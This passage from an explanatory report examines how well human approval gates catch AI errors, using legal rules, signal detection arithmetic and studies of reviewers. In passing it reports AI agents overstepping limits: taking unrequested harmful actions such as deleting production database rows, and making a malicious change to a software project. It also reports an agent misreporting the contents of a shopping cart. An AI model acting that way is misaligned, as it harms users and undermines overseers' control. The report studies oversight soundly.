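Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's log to identify those people. According to Recital 73, which explains the rule, the two people can work for the same organisation and one of them can be the system's operator. Neither Article 14(5) nor Recital 73 expressly forbids the second person from seeing the first person's answer.

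The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This could remove the second check from some uses where a false match does the most harm. Article 26 still bars police from basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on a match from a search of recorded material.

### When a second approver helps

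If one inspector finds 70% of faults, a second who is equally good and independent raises the total to 91%, because the chance that both miss a fault is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). Colleagues are rarely that independent. Each may make less effort because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

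Cymek ran two experiments in which people searched images resembling mammograms for a rare target. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks, and neither inspector made less effort than people working alone. In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from a partner. Cymek had scripted the marks to be accurate for most of the session and then to disappear, as if the partner had become tired. The second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for the first inspectors. They still found about three of the nine unmarked targets, roughly as many as people working alone. Teams found about six of the nine but also raised more false alarms.

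This suggests that seeing a colleague's answer does less harm than feared. But in an earlier experiment by Cymek, in which participants also had other tasks to do, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results put in considerably less effort. A caseworker with a full queue is probably more like those participants. Hiding the first decision has little downside and removes the temptation to copy it.

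A second reviewer doesn't help catch errors caused by faulty evidence that both reviewers rely on. Suppose each caseworker at the agency catches half of the 300 wrong suspensions. Two caseworkers working independently would catch 225. But if 100 of the errors can't be detected from the file because the wage records are out of date, two caseworkers would catch only about 188. Calling the claimant might be more useful than adding another reviewer.

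The second review also adds work and false rejections. If each caseworker wrongly rejects 5% of correct suspensions, the second would still have to open 9,365 files, and false rejections would rise from 485 to about 946. A second approver makes more sense for rare decisions with severe consequences. In Kang and colleagues' hospital example, a second clinician must independently review and sign changes to drugs whose safe and harmful doses are close together.

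### Approving a plan or each step

An agent's work can require dozens of actions, and a reviewer can approve the whole plan at the start or each action as it comes. A plan shows the overall goal but leaves out details that the agent has yet to discover. For example, a reviewer might reasonably approve a plan to delete databases that nobody has opened for 90 days, without knowing that one of them holds the payroll. A reviewer who approves each action sees the exact name of the database but can miss the larger pattern, as in the case of the invoices.

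Step approval is also slow. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, say that longer agent tasks often involve 30 steps and last 10 to 30 minutes. The median decision time with Hossain and colleagues' most effective screen was 33 seconds, and at that pace approving 30 steps would take about 17 minutes. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

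Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they should save the most time. It compares the time needed for a check with the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the model assumes the user can repair an error by redoing steps. It would need a different rule for permanent deletions, which must wait for approval even if the check slows the task.

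*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to rely on AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

A sensible design for the server agent would use both kinds of approval. An engineer first approves a plan with limits, such as which servers the agent may touch and how much it may remove. The agent then works alone within those limits, but the gate holds every permanent deletion and any step outside the plan. For each held step, the engineer sees the exact command and what the agent has already done. Experiments with real reviewers are needed to determine which method leads them to reject more bad actions.

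### One suspension from start to finish

On Monday, the agency's model proposes stopping a claimant's payment due on Friday. The model has treated the claimant's wages from six weeks of fruit picking as permanent income.

The proposal would stop a payment, so the trigger catches it. The software saves the proposal as pending, along with the letter to the claimant, and the payment system will not stop the payment without a matching approval. The servers restart on Tuesday night, and the proposal is still in the queue on Wednesday morning.

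A caseworker opens the case and sees the proposed suspension, the eligibility rule and the employer's wage reports, which come from outside the model. The reports list six weeks of pay and then nothing. The caseworker knows the earnings rules, has no target for saving money and can reject the proposal without asking anyone. But the claimant did earn something this month, and the caseworker isn't sure how the rules treat seasonal work, so the case goes to a specialist. The specialist receives the file without the caseworker's opinion.

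The specialist is on leave. At noon on Thursday the software passes the case to another specialist, with a deadline of six o'clock. If nobody answers by then, the request expires and the claimant receives the full payment.

The second specialist answers at three. The claimant still qualifies, but this month's wages reduce the payment by $60. The specialist changes the suspension to a $60 deduction and approves it. The approval covers only that deduction from that payment, so the payment system would reject any attempt by the software to stop the payment or deduct the $60 again.

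On Friday the claimant receives the payment, less $60, with a letter explaining the deduction. The log contains the model's original proposal, the wage reports, the names of the caseworker and specialist, the time of each step and the reason for the change. If the claimant disputes the deduction, the appeals officer can see who decided on it and why.

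## What separates review from a formality

A gate can have a trigger, a hold, good evidence and a full record, and still stop nothing. If the caseworker in the example above had approved the suspension at a glance, the log would still have shown a name, a time and a decision.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they can change the outcome (causal power), know enough to see when and how to change it (epistemic access), are in command of their own actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

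### Four caseworkers

Suppose a caseworker reads the fruit picker's file, sees that the job has ended and rejects the suspension. The payment stops anyway, because the payment system works from the model's original list. This caseworker lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a choice with no effect a "pseudo-option" and distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive. A rejection that takes 40 minutes of paperwork is a real option, although few caseworkers will choose it.

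People seem to notice when they have no real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had one. This result is about how people felt, not how many errors they caught. Still, a caseworker who has learned that rejections have no effect has little reason to keep reading files.

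Another caseworker can stop any suspension, but the screen shows only the model's finding that the claimant earns too much. The caseworker lacks epistemic access, which means sufficient, even if imperfect, knowledge of the situation, including the possible interventions and their effects. The order of the information also matters, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues mention having reviewers make up their own minds before they see the output. That would be hard at the agency because the queue contains only files the model proposed for suspension, so reviewers already know the output. The agency would have to mix in files that the model had not flagged.

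Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through. A conscientious caseworker with all the right documents can lose it by the 80th file of the day. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The agency's queue is similarly dull because 97 of every 100 proposals are correct. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems also erodes the critical thinking and professional skill that checking depends on, so a caseworker could become less able to recognise errors even when alert. Some of their evidence comes from tasks such as essay writing, so it is uncertain how far it applies to benefit files.

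The last caseworker has a working reject button, the wage reports and a clear head, but gets a bonus for every payment stopped, so their intentions don't fit the role. Bad incentives can also encourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override a system to feel needed. Making reviewers explain their decisions can encourage care, but if only rejections require a written report, some reviewers will approve files to avoid writing one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, though it won't stop someone who means harm.

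Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps a person gain and keep the four conditions, not as a fifth condition, which is why training can improve all four. They also point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On that view, the agency can't fairly blame a caseworker who saw only the model's summary, even though the caseworker's approval is in the log. They warn against reading this as an account of legal responsibility.

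All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Privacy law's rules on solely automated decisions would be easy to avoid if any click by a person counted as review. European data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017. As *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes them, a decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in a summary of its own and the European guidance that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They have to weigh it up and interpret it, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

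The UK later put the idea into statute. Since 5 February 2026, a decision there has counted as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change the decision, be trained well enough to understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data and factors behind the decision.

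The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision before it applies to anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement, and an appeal comes too late. This comes close to requiring an approval gate for any organisation that wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions. The guidance is not final, however, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

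California's privacy regulations have a shorter test. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These tests all cover causal power and epistemic access, but none directly covers self-control or intentions. Words such as "token" and "routinely" only hint at them. A recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows why this gap matters. A hiring manager can see each candidate's answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although the manager has the authority, training and information, the ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. The same procedure can therefore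 involve a human meaningfully for some applicants but not others. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to had thought they were only using the tools to support decisions.

The consequences of failing the test depend on the jurisdiction. In the EU, an agency whose caseworkers rubber-stamped suspensions would be acting unlawfully unless one of Article 22's exceptions applied. In the UK, the agency could generally go ahead, but it would have to inform claimants and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

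The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that the decisions were fully automated. Uber has appealed, and its spokesperson said that company policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Such a policy would not show whether anyone reviewed a particular driver's suspension.

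A reviewer could meet every one of these legal criteria and still miss most errors, for instance because the wage records are out of date. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises the EU's own institutions, considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This standard is more demanding and harder to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real reviewers, which take a lot of resources.

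### Counting what a gate stops

A gate's impact depends on four numbers. N is the number of outputs that reach reviewers, and p is the share of them that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and the false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that they stop. Suppose the agency's caseworkers have a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Both rates are hypothetical, and experiments have found very different ones for different tasks.

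| Result | Formula | Each month at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions stopped | N × p × c | 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.60 = 180 |
| Wrong suspensions that go through | N × p × (1 − c) | 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 120 |
| Correct suspensions blocked | N × (1 − p) × f | 10,000 × 0.97 × 0.05 = 485 |

With the gate, about 1.3% of the suspensions that take effect are wrong, down from 3%. But the caseworkers reject 665 proposals, and only 27% of those rejections are right. Most are wrong because the 5% false rejection rate applies to 9,700 files, while the 60% catch rate applies to only 300.

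Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The caseworkers make the right decision on 9,395 files, or 94%, but someone who approved everything without looking would be right 97% of the time, and so would rank above them on accuracy.

The number of rejections is not a much better guide. A caseworker who wanted to look diligent could reject every 20th file without reading it. That would produce 500 rejections a month, not far from 665, but only about 15 of them would be wrong suspensions.

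The gate stops 180 wrongful suspensions a month but also blocks 485 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each kind of error costs. If a wrongful suspension does $2,000 of harm, as in the earlier calculation, the gate prevents $360,000 of harm a month. Before staff time, it breaks even if each correct suspension it blocks costs the agency about $742 in payments it doesn't owe. A second review of rejected files could reduce those payments.

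The share of rejections that are right also falls as the model improves. If only 1% of proposals were wrong, the same caseworkers would stop 60 errors and block 495 correct suspensions. About one rejection in nine would be right, even though the caseworkers were no worse at their job. Managers who saw those figures might well press them to reject fewer proposals.

### Stricter reviewing and better evidence

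An obvious response to the 120 errors that go through is to tell caseworkers to be stricter. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) offers a way to think about the effect of doing so. It applies signal detection theory, a framework from psychology that separates two factors combined in an error count, sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the evidence they perceive.

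In a simple model, each file makes the caseworker more or less suspicious. Wrong suspensions arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct suspensions look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary. The caseworker has to set a threshold and reject every suspension above it. Lowering the threshold rejects more of the wrong suspensions, which raises c, but also more of the correct ones, which raises f.

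Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Psychologists call it d′ ("d-prime"). If suspicion in both groups follows a normal curve of the same width,

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For the agency, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. The table shows what happens when the caseworkers move the line, and when they get better evidence.

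| Caseworkers | d′ | c | f | Errors stopped | Errors that go through | Correct suspensions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 1.9 | 33% | 1% | 100 | 200 | 97 |
| As in the example | 1.9 | 60% | 5% | 180 | 120 | 485 |
| Stricter | 1.9 | 85% | 20% | 256 | 44 | 1,940 |
| Better evidence | 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 241 | 59 | 485 |

As review gets stricter, it blocks more correct suspensions for each extra error it stops. Moving from the lenient standard to the original one blocks about five correct suspensions for each extra error stopped, and the next step up blocks about 19. Better evidence, such as up-to-date wage reports, can raise the catch rate to 80% without blocking any more correct suspensions. Or caseworkers could use it to keep the catch rate at 60% and cut the number of correct suspensions blocked to about 120.

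In practice, changes to an approval process tend to affect both how well reviewers tell harmful requests from harmless ones and how willing they are to reject requests. In the experiment on approval screens described earlier, volunteers with the most informative screen stopped more harmful requests than those with the barest one, but they were also more willing to say no and rejected more harmless requests. By a rough calculation from the totals, d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds apart, was about 1.8 with the most informative screen and 1.3 with the barest.

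Evidence helps only if the reviewer notices it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists obstacles to this, including a badly designed interface, too little time, and lapses in attention or training. For example, a wage report on the fourth tab of a screen may not improve the reviewer's d′.

The four caseworkers would affect these numbers differently. A caseworker without epistemic access would have a lower d′. A bonus for stopping payments shifts the line towards approval, even if the caseworker can recognise the errors. A caseworker without causal power may reject the right files, but the catch rate that matters to claimants is zero. Lapses of attention lower both rates. A caseworker who reads half the files and approves the rest unread would have a catch rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 2.5%, so 210 errors would go through. Telling this person to be stricter would help only with the files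 they read.

Unfairness is harder to count because, as Langer and colleagues note, reviewers can't detect it until somebody has chosen a standard of fairness. If the model wrongly suspends seasonal workers twice as often as office workers, but is right about most people in both groups, two caseworkers with different standards could disagree about whether the same file contains an error.

### When checking means redoing the work

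Better evidence takes time to read. Relins and Birks (2026) discuss policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* and argue that with general-purpose AI, this reading uses up the time the system was meant to save. They use "general-purpose AI" to mean models such as Claude or GPT-4 that can attempt any task described in ordinary language.

Relins and Birks compare general-purpose models with narrow tools, such as software that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. An officer who uses such a score doesn't repeat the calculation. The tool has a known error rate, and the officer adds context it lacks and decides whether the score makes sense. A general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself, for example by summarising the evidence in a case. To find a mistake in the summary, the officer must either know the correct analysis already or work it out. The model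 contributes nothing if the officer already knows the analysis, and saves no work if the officer has to do it anyway. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can save more work only by accepting less oversight.

The argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose a model summarises a 300-page case file and leaves out a witness who contradicts the others. Nothing in the summary indicates the gap, so the officer will find it only by reading the file. Relins and Birks make the related point that an analysis can mislead even when every statement in it is true. If the file takes five hours to read and the summary an hour to write, an officer who reads everything still saves most of the hour, though that is probably much less than the force hoped for.

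The argument is weaker for mistakes in what the model did write. If the summary gives a page number for the claim that a witness saw a red van, the officer can check it in a minute. The dilemma also leaves out partial checks. An officer who knows the area may spot an impossible journey time without redoing the analysis, so the catch rate can be between zero and 100%.

Some outputs take far less work to check than to produce. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a 200-digit number takes a great deal of computing, but anyone with a computer can check the answer with one multiplication. This works because correctness is clearly defined and the check covers all of it. Automatic software tests, by contrast, usually cover only part of what matters. Relins and Birks cite work by Rein (2025), who found that AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. According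 to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers nevertheless tend to assume that code is correct once it passes.

The benefits agency falls in between. A caseworker who reads the eligibility rule and the wage reports is making the same decision they would have made without the model, so Relins and Birks are right that checking means redoing it. The model saves time by finding the cases to review. If the agency has 400,000 claimants and a file takes ten minutes, reviewing everyone would take about 67,000 hours, while reviewing the model's 10,000 proposals would take about 1,700, so the agency can redo every decision the model proposes. It would lose that advantage if it asked the model to write long assessments of how claimants' disabilities affect their work, because a caseworker would have to go through the medical records to check each one.

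Relins and Birks would apply their warnings to any system built on a general-purpose model, however narrow its task. Their reasons go beyond the effort of checking and include biases that are hard to detect in free text. But the effort of checking depends more on the kind of output than on the kind of model. For example, a general-purpose model can answer a yes-or-no question about eligibility, and the agency can score its answers against closed cases.

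An organisation can also measure how much time the model saves before it commits to a gate. It could give experienced staff a set of cases with known errors in the model's output, give similar staff the same cases without the output, and compare how long each group takes and how many mistakes it makes. If reviewers catch the errors only when they take as long as the people working from scratch, the model isn't saving any time.

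## How often reviewers catch errors

The 60% catch rate in the agency example was an assumption. In studies that tested reviewers on known errors, overall catch rates ranged from about one in seven to three in four. The rate depends on the task, the evidence and how often errors occur.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so each prompt is a small approval gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people use these prompts. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester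 approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Testers stopped only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

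| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company had run a command only when both the check and a person allowed it, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. The commands that the check missed probably looked less alarming to people than the ones it blocked.

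The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The test conditions probably lowered the testers' score. They worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and would have lost nothing if a command had wiped it. A developer whose own work was at risk might have read more carefully. The published results also give no false rejection rate for the testers, so some of the 143 may have rejected many prompts without recognising the danger. Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default for most individual and team users, and published the study to support that decision.

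Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also conceded that the check is arguably worse than carefully approving every action by hand. The experiment with the testers measured how people ordinarily respond to permission prompts, and a careful reviewer may do far better.

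### What users approve in their own work

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post reported 93%. Most commands are safe, so users could approve this often without being careless.

A comparison within the same product is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny evidently do read and disagree when the question interests them. However, a user can reject a sound plan just because they would rather do the work another way, whereas few people have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder. The 39% therefore suggests that users are paying attention, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

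Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites other Anthropic data showing that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

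Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harmful actions at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

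This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless auto-mode sessions more readily, the auto-mode percentage would fall even if the two modes were equally safe. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a prompt before every command makes an agent's work safer.

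### Recruiters and lenders

People clicking through a coding agent's prompts might not resemble professionals who decide about other people. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how their chosen applicant had performed.

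About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men, and to a lesser extent Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic, discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair system, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not remove bias based on nationality.

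The professionals often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but its bias still shifted their choices. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following either system completely. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

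The experiment did not produce a catch rate, because no single recommendation counted as an error. Choosing one man over one woman with similar qualifications does not by itself show discrimination, which appears only across many choices. This is a reason to doubt that a reviewer who sees one file at a time could stop it. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. They also rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

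### Doctors with a wrong second opinion

Medical studies can test this more cleanly because researchers can plant an answer that is definitely wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. The doctors could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

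Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages include three cases in which both groups saw correct AI suggestions. If seeing flawed suggestions elsewhere didn't lower scores on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

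The doctors could choose whether to use the AI. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that neither training nor the freedom to ignore a tool reliably protects people from its mistakes.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without AI. A reviewer who could have found the right answer alone may therefore miss it after seeing a wrong one from an AI.

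The pattern is older than language models. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

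| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, readers' experience made almost no difference. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers gave the right rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. An organisation that measured its reviewers only on cases the AI got right could conclude that junior staff were as good as senior staff. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the percentages directly to hospitals because the AI system was simulated. The 30% error rate is also probably far higher than a hospital would tolerate.

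### Staff who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence for human review comes from a technical fault at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls to investigate, and since August 2016 a model has given them risk scores from 1 to 20. The fault gave the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done in real cases up to the end of 2017.

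Staff were good at noticing risk that the model had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They investigated high-risk families about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was right. The results of the investigations supported their judgment. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

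The record on false alarms was more mixed. Calls with the highest scores were labeled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They still investigated only 66% of these calls, and 57% of those labeled by mistake.

Staff therefore stopped 43% of the wrong mandatory flags, a much higher share than the software testers caught. But they also rejected 34% of all mandatory flags, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about a third of the errors, so staff did only somewhat better than chance. Some of their rejections of correct flags may also have been sensible, because the score leaves out some relevant facts, such as whether the family had been investigated the month before.

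The hotline staff caught false alarms less reliably than missed risks, which is bad news for the benefits agency because a wrongful suspension is a false alarm. Staff may have found missed risks easier to act on because a caller's description of an injured child is hard to ignore, while a caller has little to describe when nothing is wrong in a family. A seasonal worker's file similarly contains no dramatic fact that contradicts the model.

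De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did as well as they did because they heard the call themselves, could look up the correct history in the family's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the model existed. The study cannot separate these causes, and nobody knows whether people who started the job with a score already on the screen would have done as well.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a human reviewer who refused an AI agent's malicious change to a public software project, although the institute found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that compared the notes of doctors who had a medical chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes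 apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans showed no significant differences. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they caught its mistakes, since a doctor can disregard an assessment without noticing what is wrong with it.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The catch rates come from very different tasks, so ranking them proves little by itself. Comparing them with how often errors occur does help to test explanations.

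| Reviewers | How common errors were | Share of errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Software testers (Anthropic) | One prompt in each session | 14% |
| Radiologists (*Automation Bias in Mammography*) | 30% of suggestions after the first ten | 20% to 46%, by experience |
| Child-welfare staff (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | A minority of scores | 43% of wrong mandatory flags |
| Volunteers with four approval screens (Hossain and colleagues) | 50% of requests | 45% to 76%, by screen |

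Automation bias is the most general cause, and it occurs even when errors are common. The radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in almost one in three images and still followed most of the wrong suggestions. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A caseworker who approves a wrongful suspension despite such evidence commits the first kind. An approval gate that shows reviewers only the cases the model has flagged can prevent errors of commission but not errors of omission. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research which found that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, and that people rely less on a machine when they expect to answer for their decisions.

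Language models may make the problem worse because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no studies that tested it directly.

Reviewers are much better at noticing visible failures than errors in work that appears to succeed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code was either correct, failed an automatic check, or contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, while others produced evidence of it but misread it.

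This helps explain why people overestimate their own reviewing. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, several people said they didn't realise they weren't checking until an output went visibly wrong. One started verifying properly after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Reviewers who approve a wrongful suspension get no such warning, because the payment stops as instructed and the letter goes out.

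A process that looks reasonable can be just as misleading. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a technology firm working with an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In ten of the 12 attempts, the participant left a wrong answer uncorrected. In another task, the participant read and believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart held two. In a later study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had gone about the job sensibly.

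Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. The classic demonstration comes from research on visual search, not AI. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe's group found that this was mainly because people changed their threshold. After a long run of images without a target, they needed stronger evidence to report one, and they gave up searching sooner.

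At the agency, about one in 33 files a caseworker opens contains an error, and a better model would make errors rarer still. If only 0.3% of the model's proposals were wrong, and the caseworkers' catch rate fell from 60% to 30% because they had stopped expecting errors, wrongful suspensions would still drop from 120 a month to 21. Claimants would be better off, but caseworkers would catch only nine errors a month instead of 180, for the same 10,000 reviews.

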